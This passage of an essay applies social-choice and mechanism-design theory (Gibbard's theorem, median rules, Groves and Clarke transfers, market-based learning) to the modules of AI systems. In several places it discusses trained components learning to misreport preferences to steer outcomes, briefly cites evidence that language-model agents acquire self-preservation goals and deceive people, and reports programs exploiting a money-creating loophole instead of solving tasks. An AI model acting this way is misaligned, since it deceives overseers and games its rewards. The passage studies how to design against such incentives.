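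A single disagreement resolved in module 1's favour therefore makes it a dictator. If B had won in the first row, module 2 would be the dictator by the same reasoning. Induction extends the result to any number of modules.

### Scores, approvals and negotiations

An engineer might hope to do better by collecting something other than rankings, but Gibbard proved a more general theorem that covers these cases as well. He defined a *game form* as any scheme in which an outcome depends on what the participants do. As Vlek sets it out, it is a function

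g : S₁ × … × Sₙ → X

where Sᵢ is the set of strategies open to participant i and X is the set of outcomes. A strategy could be a ranking, a list of scores, or a complete plan for what to say in each round of a negotiation. A game form is *straightforward* if every participant has a dominant strategy whatever its preferences are. Gibbard's theorem is that every straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes has a dictator, meaning a participant who can force any of the outcomes by choosing a suitable strategy.

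For example, suppose three modules each approve as many plans as they like, and the plan with the most approvals wins, with ties again going to the earlier letter. The first module prefers A to B and B to C. If the second module approves only B and the third approves A and B, the first should approve only A, which then ties with B and wins. If the second approves only C and the third approves B and C, the first should approve both A and B. B then ties with C and wins, whereas C would win if the first module approved only A. Neither of these ballots is exactly a lie, but the first module has to guess what the others will do to choose between them.

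A voting rule that collects rankings and plays each participant's dominant strategy for them is strategy-proof, by the same simulation argument as in the revelation principle. It can also still reach every outcome. Suppose some set of actions produces outcome x, and every participant ranks x first. If the participants switch to their dominant strategies one at a time, no switch can leave the participant making it with anything worse than x, so x still wins. The voting rule therefore has at least three attainable outcomes and must have a dictator. Gibbard proved that a dictator must exist by turning the voting rule into a method of ranking all the outcomes and applying Arrow's theorem, an earlier impossibility result about such methods.

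### Whether the lies matter in practice

The theorem guarantees only that a profitable lie exists for some set of rankings, so an engineer might accept a rule under which such lies are rare. Meir reviews attempts to find such a rule. Mossel and Rácz proved that when all rankings are equally likely, the chance of a profitable lie can be very small only if the rule almost always agrees with a dictatorship or with a rule that has just two possible winners. Their lower bound on this chance shrinks only polynomially as the numbers of voters and options grow. Under plurality, the chance is about 1/√n for n voters, which is negligible in a national election but not among five modules. Real components would not have random rankings, so the chance in an actual system could be much higher or lower.

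A successful lie may also be hard to find, depending on the voting rule. For Borda's rule, which gives points for each place in a ranking, Meir describes a simple method that finds one whenever one exists. The manipulator ranks the plan it wants first, then fills each lower place with any plan that can go there without overtaking the first in total points. For some other rules, finding a successful lie is NP-hard, including one that first eliminates half the plans in pairwise contests and then holds a plurality vote.

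People often vote sincerely because they don't know how others will vote or don't think it through. Vlek quotes the observation that such ignorance and stupidity are "just the ordinary conditions of human existence". But training an AI component may repeat the same vote many thousands of times and reinforce whatever report led to a higher reward, so the component can come to misreport without any information about how voting works.

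### Preferences the designer can rule out

The theorem assumes that the rule works for every ranking. The proof uses this assumption in the step where module 2 moves A to the bottom of its ranking. If no module could ever have that ranking, this step would fail and the rule might not need a dictator.

The best-known case is *single-peaked preferences*. The outcomes lie along a line, each component has one ideal point, and on each side of that point it ranks outcomes lower the further away they are. Suppose five modules must share one time limit for a search, and their ideal limits are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 minutes. The *median rule* asks each module for its ideal and picks the middle one, which is 5.

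The module whose ideal is 8 can't lengthen the search by misreporting. If it reports anything above 5, the middle number is still 5. If it reports 4, the middle number falls to 4, which is further from its ideal. Similarly, the modules with ideals below 5 can't shorten the search by misreporting, and the module whose ideal is 5 already gets its ideal. Taking the average would work much less well, because the average of the true ideals is 5.4, and the module whose ideal is 8 could raise it to exactly 8 by reporting 21.

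The median is also arguably a good choice. As *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) recounts, Duncan Black showed in 1948 that it is the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote.

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules of this kind, in which participants report only their ideal points. He found that every strategy-proof rule that treats all participants alike adds some fixed ballots to the real ones and takes the median. For example, adding four fixed ballots at 0 minutes to the modules' ideals of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9 gives a median of 2, the lowest ideal. A designer can therefore let the most cautious module set a speed limit or a spending limit without giving any module a reason to lie. Adding only two fixed ballots at 0 gives 3, which leans towards caution without letting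 one module decide.

*Strategic voting on single-crossing domains* (Saporiti, 2006) shows that strategy-proof rules also exist when preferences are *single-crossing*. This means that the participants can be lined up so that, for any two outcomes, everyone who prefers the first is on one side and everyone who prefers the second is on the other. These rules are also versions of the median.

These results are less helpful when there is more than one quantity to choose. If modules have to agree on both a vehicle's speed and its following distance, they can take the median of each separately, but only if a module's ideal distance doesn't depend on the speed. If the designer has to allow for preferences in which the two interact, even slightly, the impossibility result applies again. The results are also less helpful for the many choices between plans that can't be arranged along a line.

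### When training leaves preferences unknown

A designer of components often doesn't have to allow for every ranking when a module is small and an engineer wrote its reward by hand. If a module's reward is −(x − m)², where x is the chosen search time and m is the ideal time that only the module can observe, its preferences are single-peaked by construction, as long as it actually pursues that reward. Single-peaked preferences require much less of training than giving every module the right goal, because the modules can have quite different ideal search times.

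The case is harder for language models, because nobody writes down their preferences. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews studies that had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and found coherent preferences, especially in more capable models. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points to evidence that agents built on such models can acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and will deceive people or other agents. Coherence makes the theorem more relevant, since a component without stable preferences can't really have a dominant strategy, but coherent preferences can still rank outcomes in any order.

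If the designer assumes single-peaked preferences and is wrong about one module, the median rule stops being strategy-proof for that module. Suppose the module whose ideal is 9 minutes runs a search that returns nothing until it finishes. Any shorter time is wasted, so the module prefers 3 minutes to 5. If it reports 0 instead of 9, the ideals become 0, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and the median falls from 5 to 3. The other four modules have no reason to lie, because the guarantee for each of them depends only on its own preferences. But the system spends too little time on the search, and its records make it look as if the module wanted no search at all.

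An engineer could test for such preferences by asking a model to choose between many pairs of search times. But the answers would themselves be reports, and the model may gain by misreporting if the engineer will use them to choose the voting rule. Observing the model's choices when they have real effects would give better evidence, although it can't cover every situation in which the model will later vote.

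### Decisions with only two outcomes

Many decisions inside an AI system have only two options, such as whether to allow an action or whether to stop a run. The theorem doesn't apply to these decisions, and Meir gives a short proof that majority vote is strategy-proof for them. A module has no reason to lie if its preferred option wins, and if that option loses, the module could only lie by voting for the winner, which wouldn't change the result.

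The same reasoning works for any rule under which an extra vote for an option can never make it lose. An engineer can therefore require a two-thirds majority, or let an action go ahead only if all five monitors approve. Requiring unanimous approval gives each monitor a veto, which it can use if it wants the action blocked.

Splitting a larger decision into pairwise votes brings back the incentive to misreport preferences. This can happen, for example, when three modules vote first between A and B, and then between the winner and C.

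| Module | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | B, C, A |
| 3 | C, A, B |

If all three modules vote sincerely, A beats B with the votes of modules 1 and 3, and then C beats A with the votes of modules 2 and 3, so module 1 gets its last choice. If module 1 instead votes for B in the first round, B beats A and then C, and module 1 gets its second choice. Each vote is between two options, but the whole procedure has three possible outcomes and no dictator, so by Gibbard's theorem it can't give every module a dominant strategy. Two-way votes are safe from strategic voting only if the whole decision has two outcomes, or if no module's preference in one vote depends on the results of the others.

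### Choosing by chance

The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use chance. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) discusses one such rule, now known as *random dictatorship*, which draws one ballot at random and chooses the option ranked first on it. In the vote at the start of this section, A and B would each win with probability 40% and C with probability 20%. If the fifth module lied by putting B first, it would only move its own 20% chance from its favourite plan to its second choice. Random dictatorship is strategy-proof for any preferences, and it gives every module the same chance of deciding.

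A second scheme draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. It is also strategy-proof, but it can choose an option that every voter ranks below another. If all five modules rank plan A first, B second and C third, the scheme chooses B whenever it draws B and C, which is a third of the time.

Gibbard proved that there is little else. Every strategy-proof rule that uses chance is a lottery over rules of two kinds, those that only one participant can affect and those that allow only two fixed outcomes. If there are at least three options and the rule must never choose one that everybody ranks below some other, the only possibilities left are lotteries over dictators. (These results are for ballots that rank the options without ties.)

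Random dictatorship can be wasteful because it ignores compromises. Suppose one module values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the other four value C at 1, B at 0.9 and A at 0. A random dictator chooses A with probability 20% and C with probability 80%, so the expected value is 0.2 for the first module and 0.8 for each of the others. Choosing B for certain would give all five 0.9, but a random dictator never chooses B because no module ranks it first. Gibbard used an example of this form to show that, when there are at least three options, every strategy-proof rule except an ordinary dictatorship sometimes picks a lottery when everyone would prefer another.

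The lottery has a practical advantage for software because, as Meir points out, these random rules are strategy-proof even after the draw. A module that can predict the random number generator still gains nothing by lying, though it would gain a great deal if it could influence the generator. In a system that makes thousands of similar decisions, the variation between draws may matter little because it averages out, but the loss from ignoring compromises recurs every time a compromise would have been better.

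### Rewards in place of money

The theorem does not allow for transfers, and this is probably the easiest premise for a designer to reject. The second-price auction among three modules has three possible winners, no dictator and honest bids. The theorem does not apply to it because its outcome includes the payment (for a trained module, a change in its reward), and the designer assumes a good deal about the modules' preferences. Each must prefer a smaller charge to a larger one, and a losing module must be indifferent to which of the others wins. Transfers therefore work by restricting preferences, much as the median rule does.

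### Is a dictator so bad inside a machine?

Gibbard calls his lotteries "grossly defective as a way of making community decisions", and the usual objection to a dictator is similar. But the modules of an AI system are not a community. If, as is commonly assumed, they have no interests that matter morally, ignoring a route planner's preferences is not unfair. An engineer could pick the component whose aims are closest to the designer's and let it decide everything. No component could then gain by misreporting its preferences, and the engineer would not need transfers, lotteries or assumptions about preferences.

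A dictatorship discards the information from the other components, which the engineer presumably built because they supply something useful. For example, a delivery robot might have one module that learns how much time each route saves and another that learns how much battery each route leaves.

| Route | Value to the speed module | Value to the battery module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 | 10 |
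| Middle | 8 | 7 | 15 |
| Slow | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The robot takes the fast route if the speed module is the dictator and the slow route if the battery module is. Neither dictator chooses the middle route, which has by far the highest total.

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes a design in which each subagent has its own reward and learns how much of it to expect after each possible action. The subagents report these values to an arbitrator, which picks the action whose values have the highest sum. This produces the best policy for the whole agent if each subagent learns its values based on how the whole agent actually behaves, but the result can be worse if each learns as though it would control all later actions itself.

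The arbitrator's rule isn't strategy-proof, because the speed module could make the robot take the fast route by reporting 0 for the middle route, which would change the totals to 10, 7 and 9. But training doesn't push the subagents in this design to misreport, since each one's learning algorithm adjusts its values to predict its own future reward and doesn't reward it for influencing the arbitrator. They would stop being honest if an engineer trained their reports to bring in more reward.

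Adding up values can also create a dictator by accident. *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Simpkins and Isbell, 2019) reports that agents of this kind perform worse when their modules measure reward on scales that aren't comparable. If all the speed module's values were ten times larger, the totals would be 100, 87 and 9. The robot would take the fast route, and the battery module's values would be too small to change this.

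A dictator that listened to the other components before deciding could use their information, but they would again have a reason to lie, as the first drone lied to the second in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. If the dictator ignores them, they have no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, so training won't push their reports towards accuracy.

A *serial dictatorship* wastes somewhat less information than an ordinary dictatorship. The first component picks its favourite outcome, but if several tie for first place, a second component (Gibbard calls it the "prime henchman") chooses among them. Suppose a safety module ranks all plans that pass its tests equally, above all those that fail. It can go first and rule out the unsafe plans, and a planning module can then choose the best of the rest. Both do best by reporting truthfully. But if the safety module even slightly prefers one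 safe plan to all the others, it will name only that plan and leave the planning module nothing to decide. The planning module also has no way to report that a plan the safety module narrowly ruled out would have been far more useful.

### Preferences and facts

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns components that report their preferences. Often a designer would rather know what a component has observed, such as whether a test passed or how likely a program is to crash. Preferences are private, so the system cannot check a reported ranking. But when a component reports how likely a program is to crash, the system can run the program and reward the component according to what happens.

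A profitable lie is harder to define when the reports are about facts. Meir discusses *judgement aggregation*, in which several judges answer a set of logically connected yes-or-no questions and a rule combines their answers. For example, monitors might judge whether a program changed a protected file, whether it used a stolen password, and whether the run needs review, which it does if either of the first two is true. A monitor's preferences might depend on the final answer to just one question, or on how many of the final answers match its own. They might also rank one set of answers above another only if no answer is worse from the monitor's point of view. A rule may be strategy-proof under one of these assumptions and not under another, and the theorem can't be used to determine which assumption fits a given monitor.

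A component that reports facts may still have preferences about what the system does with them. If a monitor prefers plan B and can predict that the system will drop plan A after a warning, then a warning about A is in effect a vote for B. When there are three or more plans and no rewards for accuracy, Gibbard's theorem for game forms applies to such warnings as it does to ballots.

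## Reward as payment: Groves mechanisms and budget balance

Payments let an auction avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite impossibility result, and changes to a component's reward can serve as payments inside an AI system. Economists know exactly which payments make honesty a dominant strategy when the designer wants an *efficient* choice, meaning the outcome with the highest total value to the components.

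The main assumption is that a unit of transfer is worth the same to a component whichever outcome the system picks. The payoff formula from the first section, u = v(x, t) + p, includes this assumption because it adds the transfer p to the value of the outcome. Economists call such a payoff *quasi-linear*. People's payoffs are only roughly quasi-linear, because a poor bidder may mind a charge more than a rich one does. An engineer can make a component's payoff exactly quasi-linear by adding the value and the transfer in code, as long as the training algorithm doesn't distort the sum afterwards.

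### The Groves transfer

Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 showed that a scheme can provide public goods efficiently when payoffs are quasi-linear. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, economists before 1970 generally believed that no scheme could, because people would understate what the goods were worth to them.

In a Groves mechanism, each component reports what every outcome is worth to it, and the system picks the outcome x* with the highest reported total. Component i then receives the transfer

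pᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(x*) − hᵢ

where v̂ⱼ is the value that component j reported, and hᵢ is any amount that depends only on the other components' reports. Component i's payoff is therefore

vᵢ(x*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ v̂ⱼ(x*) − hᵢ.

The component can't change hᵢ, so its reward is highest when the system picks the outcome that maximises the component's true value plus the others' reported values. If the component reports truthfully, the system maximises exactly that sum, so a false report can't increase its reward. This holds even when the others' reports are false, so honesty is a dominant strategy.

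The simplest choice is to set every hᵢ to zero, which makes each component's payoff the total for the whole group. Ordinary neural networks come close to this because all their parts train on one loss. But a Groves mechanism has to build the common objective from the components' reports, since the engineer doesn't know their values.

### Clarke's version

Clarke sets hᵢ to the highest total value that the other components could have reached without component i. Component i then pays the loss its report causes the others, which is zero if the report doesn't change the outcome.

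| Module | Value of plan A | Value of plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 4 |

The system picks A. Without module 1 it would have picked B, which is worth a total of 4 to the other two modules, while A is worth 0 to them. So module 1 pays 4 and keeps a gain of 1. Removing just module 2 or just module 3 would not have changed the choice of A, so neither of them pays anything.

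As in the second-price auction, module 1 can't lower its charge by understating its value, and if it reports less than 4, it loses A and its gain of 1. Module 2 could get B by claiming that B is worth 4.5 to it. But the system would have picked A without it, for a total of 5 to the others, who now get only 1. Module 2 would pay 4 for a plan worth 3 to it. (Modules 2 and 3 could get B for nothing if they both exaggerated enough, since dominance only rules out gains from one component's lie at a time.)

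The second-price auction is a special case in which the outcomes are the possible winners. The winner pays the second-highest value because that is what the others would have gained without the winner. Clarke's charges also remove Alice's incentive to lie in the scheduling example from the first section, where she got her favourite day by understating the value of Tuesday. If she is honest, the meeting falls on Tuesday, she pays 3, and she is left with 8 − 3 = 5. If she lies to move it to Wednesday, she pays 8 and is left with 10 − 8 = 2.

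### Why other transfers don't work

*Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Laffont and Green, 1977) proved that Groves mechanisms are the only ones that are both strategy-proof and efficient when every preference is possible. Holmstrom (1979) extended this result to narrower preference domains that are "smoothly connected", which roughly means that any possible set of values can change gradually into any other without leaving the domain.

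Module 1 shows why this matters. Given the other two reports, the system picks A whenever module 1 reports more than 4. Suppose the system charges module 1 an amount c when it picks A. If c were more than 4, module 1 would understate a value just above 4 to avoid the charge. If c were less than 4, it would exaggerate a value just below 4 to get A. So c has to be exactly 4. But if module 1's value could only be 2 or 5, any charge between 2 and 5 would keep it honest. Holmstrom also gives an example in which a gap in the domain allows transfers that don't have Groves's form.

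Kevin Roberts asked in 1979 what happens if the designer doesn't insist on the highest total. Suppose at least three outcomes are attainable, and each component might attach any values at all to them. Roberts proved that transfers can then make honesty dominant only if the system picks the outcome that maximises

Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ(x) + c(x)

for some fixed weights wᵢ, none of them negative and not all zero, and some fixed bonus or penalty c(x) for each outcome. Economists call such a rule an *affine maximiser*. The transfers are like Groves's, except that component i's transfer uses the weighted values and the bonus, divided by wᵢ.

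An engineer can steer the system's choice by giving a plan a bonus or a penalty. In the example, a bonus of 3 for plan B would make the system choose B by 7 to 5. Module 2 would pay 1, the others would pay nothing, and all three would still do best by being honest. A large penalty on a dangerous plan can keep the system from choosing it unless the components value it very highly. If only one component has a positive weight, the rule is a dictatorship.

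But Roberts's theorem excludes some rules that an engineer might prefer. For example, a cautious engineer might want the system to choose the plan whose lowest value to any monitor is highest. No transfers can make that rule strategy-proof if the monitors might have any values. It could still work if the engineer can narrow down their possible values.

### Why the transfers don't sum to zero

In the example, the system collects 4 from module 1 and pays out nothing. Sharing this surplus equally among the modules would give modules 2 and 3 a reason to exaggerate. If module 2 claims that B is worth 3.9 to it, A still wins, but module 1's charge rises from 4 to 4.9 and module 2's share rises from 1.33 to 1.63. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that, in general, sharing a surplus destroys the incentive to be honest, while throwing it away is inefficient.

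A cleverer choice of hᵢ might seem able to fix this. Let G be the highest total value for a given set of types. When n components report truthfully, their Groves transfers sum to (n − 1)G − Σhᵢ. Budget balance therefore requires

Σᵢ hᵢ = (n − 1)G

for every combination of types. To see whether this is possible, suppose module 1 might value A at 2 instead of 5, and modules 2 and 3 might each turn out to be indifferent between the plans. There are eight combinations.

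| Module 1's value for A | Module 2's value for B | Module 3's value for B | G | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | + |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 5 | − |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | − |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | + |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | − |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | + |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | + |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | − |

The sign changes whenever one module's type changes. We multiply each row's balance equation by its sign and add the eight equations. Since h₁ doesn't depend on module 1's type, it has the same value in two rows that differ only in that type. Those rows have opposite signs, so the h₁ terms cancel. The h₂ and h₃ terms cancel in the same way, so the left side sums to 0. The right side sums to 2 × (5 − 5 − 5 + 5 − 4 + 3 + 2 − 2) = −2, so no choice of the hᵢ can balance the budget in all eight cases.

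One of two ways around this problem is to use gaps in the domain. If the values in the table are the only possible ones, the system can charge module 1 a flat 3 when it gets A although module 2 wants B, charge module 2 a flat 2 when it gets B, and give module 3 whatever it collects. Module 3's report doesn't change the plan or the payments in any of the eight cases, so this method is honest, efficient and balanced. If the values could also fall anywhere in between, Holmstrom's theorem would apply and the method would fail.

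The other, easier solution is to give the whole surplus to a component that has no stake in the decision and makes no report about it. Clarke's charges are never negative, so the system never runs a deficit. Economists can't easily do this when everyone in a town will use the bridge, but an engineer can usually find or create such a component.

### When the imbalance matters

If a component's reward is only a number in a training run, imbalance probably doesn't matter. Money that a government collects and burns could have bought something, but subtracting 4 from module 1's reward takes nothing from anyone else, because the program can assign any reward. The engineer can therefore ignore the sum and choose hᵢ for other purposes.

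The choice of hᵢ can also speed up learning. Suppose 100 modules take part in a decision, and each one's value varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. If every hᵢ is zero, a module's reward includes the values of the 99 others, whose total has a standard deviation of about 10. The module would then need roughly a hundred times as many decisions to learn the effect of its own report as it would without this noise. Subtracting an estimate of the others' total removes much of the noise and doesn't affect the incentive, because the module can't influence the estimate. Reinforcement learning algorithms commonly subtract a baseline from rewards for the same reason. Clarke's hᵢ works fairly well for this, since it tends to rise and fall with the others' total.

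Large transfers cause a different problem if the training code limits the size of rewards to stabilise training, because the limit can make lying profitable. Suppose the code caps every charge at 1. Module 2 can then claim that B is worth 4.5 to it, get a plan worth 3, and be charged 1 instead of 4.

Imbalance also matters when components hold a limited currency, as in designs where modules pay one another for control. Suppose module 1 starts with 30 units, can't earn more, and pays 4 each time it faces the same decision. After seven decisions it has 2 units left and can't make the payment an honest report requires. Passing each charge to an uninvolved module would keep the total amount of currency constant, but module 1 would still run short.

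A fixed compute budget is harder still, because the transfers have to cover the compute that is used. Suppose three modules could share a scan that needs 6 units of compute and is worth 4, 3 and 1 units to them. In the version of the mechanism that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes, the scan goes ahead because its total value of 8 exceeds 6, and each module pays 6 minus the total the others reported. The first two modules pay 2 and 1 units and the third receives 1, so the system collects only 2 of the 6 units it needs. Compute is also a poor fit for quasi-linear payoffs, because extra compute is worth little to a module that has finished its task.

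### Honesty on average

Designers who need an exact balance can get it by accepting a weaker guarantee. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet showed this in 1979, and Kenneth Arrow independently found a similar mechanism. Economists often call it the *expected externality* mechanism. Each component receives the average value that the others can expect, given its own report, instead of the values they actually report. The others pay for this in equal shares.

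For example, suppose module 1 values A at either 5 or 1, module 2 values B at either 3 or 0, and each gets nothing from the other plan. Each module's two values are equally likely and independent of the other module's.

| Report | Plan chosen | Reward for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Module 1 reports 5 | Always A | 0 |
| Module 1 reports 1 | A or B, half the time each | 1.5 |
| Module 2 reports 3 | A or B, half the time each | 2.5 |
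| Module 2 reports 0 | Always A | 3 |

Each module pays the other's reward, so the transfers always sum to zero. What a module pays doesn't depend on its own report, so the payment gives it no reason to lie. Suppose module 1's value for A is 5. Before this payment, honesty gives it 5, while reporting 1 gives it an average of 4, made up of 2.5 from getting A half the time and a reward of 1.5. If its value is 1, honesty gives it an average of 2 and lying gives it 1. Module 2 also does best by being honest.

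These are only averages, though. If module 1 finds out that module 2 is indifferent, it should always report 1, because it will get A anyway and collect the extra 1.5. The designer also needs to know each type's probability to set the rewards, and would have to recalculate them whenever retraining changed the modules.

Another drawback, noted by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, is that some participants would rather stay out once they know their own type. Module 1 is in this position when its value is 1, since it gets 2 on average but pays an average of 2.75 for module 2's reward. This is a serious objection to using the mechanism on citizens or firms, but a fairly minor one for modules, because they can't leave the program.

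### Attention heads as bidders

*On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (Karpowicz, 2025) applies the balance problem within a single language model. It treats inference as an "auction of ideas", in which components such as attention heads use their knowledge to compete for influence over the answer. The paper originally claimed that no language model that combines knowledge in a non-trivial way can have four desirable properties at once, so some hallucination is unavoidable.

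A later revision defines the properties as follows:

- *Truthfulness*: reporting its knowledge accurately is a dominant strategy for each component.
- *Conservation*: the transfers to all components sum to zero.
- *Participation*: no component with relevant knowledge ends up with a negative payoff.
- *Optimality*: the answer maximises its total value to the components, minus a cost for false or missing facts.

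Truthfulness and optimality together force the transfers into Groves's form, given a suitably connected domain. Conservation then requires

Σᵢ hᵢ = (n − 1)G − c

where G is now the highest total net of the cost, and c is the cost of the chosen answer. This is the earlier balance equation with one extra term, and the same alternating sum shows when it has no solution. The revision calls knowledge *contested* when the alternating sum isn't zero, and restricts the theorem to that case.

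Components can agree and still have contested knowledge. Leaving cost aside, suppose two heads know the same fact, which is worth 1 to the answer. The answer is worth 1 if at least one head reports the fact and 0 otherwise, so the alternating sum is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 and the budget can't balance. If they know different facts, each worth 1, the sum is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 and the budget can balance. With three heads, a shared fact prevents balance only if all three know it, so the budget can still balance when each pair shares a different fact.

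The mathematics is sound under these conditions, but it shows little about hallucination. The proof never uses participation, as Karpowicz acknowledges in the revision, so the conflict is between the other three properties. A system that gives up conservation can keep truthfulness and optimality. To show that hallucination is unavoidable, Karpowicz would therefore need a reason why a language model's transfers must balance. Karpowicz justifies conservation as a guard against making up facts, but whether an answer is made up doesn't determine whether the rewards sum to zero. According to the revision, leaving one component idle restores an exact balance among the rest. This is much like giving the surplus to an uninvolved module, and it wouldn't make any answer more accurate.

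The revision also acknowledges that the theorem depends on two assumptions. The first is that honesty must be a dominant strategy. If honesty only has to be best on average, the expected externality mechanism is efficient and balances the budget. The second is that the range of possible answers is limited. If some possible answer states all the relevant truth, that answer is best whatever the heads report, and the obstruction disappears.

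Two further theorems replace the Groves transfers with accounts that the paper stipulates. In the first, components state probabilities, the system averages them, and each component's entry is its share of the forecasting loss. Suppose two components give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to something that then happens. Their logarithmic losses average 0.40, while the loss of the averaged forecast, 0.7, is 0.36. The gap of 0.04 only means that the averaged forecast scored better than the components did on average, which is a good reason for averaging, but the paper treats it as excess confidence.

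In the other theorem, the components add up their scores for each possible next word, as the parts of a transformer do, and the account doesn't balance however they behave. If two components each favor neither of two words, each has a loss of 0.69. Their combined 50–50 forecast also has a loss of 0.69, which leaves a gap of 0.69 even though neither component favors a word. In the paper's small example, a model correctly continues "The quick brown" with "fox", giving it a probability of 31.6%, and the gap is 5.56. Treating two of the components as one would change the gap without changing the model's output. The revision acknowledges that the gap results from the accounting and can't show whether an answer is false or unsupported.

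It is also doubtful that attention heads have the payoffs the first theorem assumes. The revision suggests that a head's value for an answer could be how strongly the head activates or how much it reduces the loss, and that transfers could be training penalties. But a penalty on the size of a head's weights isn't a Groves transfer, because it doesn't depend on what the answer is worth to the other heads. If the heads share one loss, each already has the group's total as its objective, as in a Groves mechanism with every hᵢ set to zero. The transfers in that mechanism don't balance, but this causes no problems.

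### Paying for honest preferences in fine-tuning

The payoffs are much more plausible when the participants are organisations. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that fine-tunes one language model for several groups, such as hospitals with different specialities. Each group reports its size and a *reward model*, a function that scores possible responses. The company trains the language model to maximise the groups' total expected score, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

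Without payments, a group can usually do better by lying. Sun and colleagues prove that if a group likes some responses more than others but gives even the worst a positive score, it benefits from understating its score for the response it likes least, whatever the other groups report. If its lowest score is zero, whether lying helps depends on a more complicated condition, but they argue that it very likely does. A group that scores all responses equally has no reason to lie.

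Their remedy is an affine maximiser with Clarke-style charges, in which the penalty for changing the model serves as the fixed term c(x). Suppose, for example, that there are two possible responses and the original model gives each half the time. Group 1 scores them 1 and 0.5, and group 2 scores them 0.5 and 1. The groups are the same size, and the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

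| Group 1's report | Frequency of its favourite | Its true expected score | Charge | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (1 and 0.5) | 50% | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Exaggerated (1 and 0) | 62% | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

With the charges, Group 1 loses 0.03 by exaggerating instead of gaining 0.06. Sun and colleagues show that, for training objectives that respond smoothly to the reports, including this one, any other payments that make honesty dominant differ from these only by an amount that the group's own report doesn't affect. If the reward models used in training are off by at most ε for any response, a group with w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its scores.

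The test used Llama-2 7B, an open-weight language model, in two games with two groups each. In one game, one group wanted harmless answers and the other humorous ones. In the other game, the groups cared about different aspects of a summary. A group could overstate its size or exaggerate how far its preferences differed from the other group's. Both lies raised the group's score, but in every reported case its net payoff after the payments was highest when it was honest. The test covered only these two kinds of lie, and the system chose from a fixed set of models made by blending others, which avoided a full training run for each report.

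The groups in this work are outside parties that pay real money and can walk away, so the payments are designed to give an honest group a payoff of at least zero. The results would carry over to reward models inside a single developer's system only if something trained those models to influence the outcome. Normally a reward model learns to predict people's judgements and receives no payoff from the fine-tuning that follows.

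In any case, calculating the charges would also take extra computation when the participants are components. To measure how much each participant's presence harms the others, the system has to work out the best outcome without that participant, so n groups need n extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. Reusing models saved partway through the main run needs no extra training, but it no longer strictly guarantees honesty, because a group's report affects which models are available for comparison. Stopping the extra runs early keeps the guarantee, but the company may pay some groups instead of charging them.

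## Modules that bid for control

Groves transfers keep components honest about one decision at a time. But an AI system usually makes a long series of decisions, and a component's work at one step may lead to a reward only many steps later. If one module opens a door and another walks through it and collects a reward, the system needs some way to reward the first module too. Since the 1980s, researchers have tried to solve this problem by letting modules buy and sell control of the task.

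### The bucket brigade

The first such scheme was probably John Holland's *bucket brigade*, which *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber) traces to the mid-1980s. Its modules are simple rules, each with a condition, an action and a store of credit. At every step, the rules whose conditions fit the situation bid based on their credit. The highest bidders act and pay their bids to the rules that acted just before them.

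Suppose walking through the door brings a reward of 10. If the module that walks the robot through bids 6 for control, it pays 6 to the module that opened the door and keeps 4. The door opener earns 6 without receiving the reward directly, and it can spend some of this on its own bids, which pay whichever module brought the robot to the door. Credit gradually flows back this way to the start of the task. The system replaces modules that go bankrupt.

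Holland's scheme didn't conserve credit, so credit could appear from nothing and cause inflation. Jürgen Schmidhuber fixed this in 1987 with a system in which credit enters only as outside reward and leaves only through consumption. In 1989 he applied the same idea to a neural network, using its connection weights as the credit.

### The Hayek machine

Eric Baum found another flaw in Holland's scheme. Several rules can be active at once and share a reward, so a rule can profit just by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action does harm. Baum's *Hayek machine*, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, prevents this by selling the whole task to one module at a time. Baum explains in *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* that the market price then comes to approximate the future reward from using a given module.

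*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version in which the modules are small computer programs that start out as random code. Each program estimates the value of the state it would produce and bids that amount, or all its wealth if it has less. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, and collects any reward along with the next winner's bid. Rich programs create mutated copies of themselves, and programs that lose their starting capital disappear. A new program can profit only by bringing in more reward from outside, provided that everything has an owner, all trades are voluntary, no trade creates money, and the other programs make only profitable trades.

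The programs learned to copy stacks of up to 200 coloured blocks, while the competing methods that Baum and Durdanovic tried managed at most 8. When Baum and Durdanovic changed the rules so that money could appear from nothing, the programs learned to exploit this instead of solving the problems. When they picked winners at random, with chances proportional to the bids, the system never solved a problem with more than 6 blocks.

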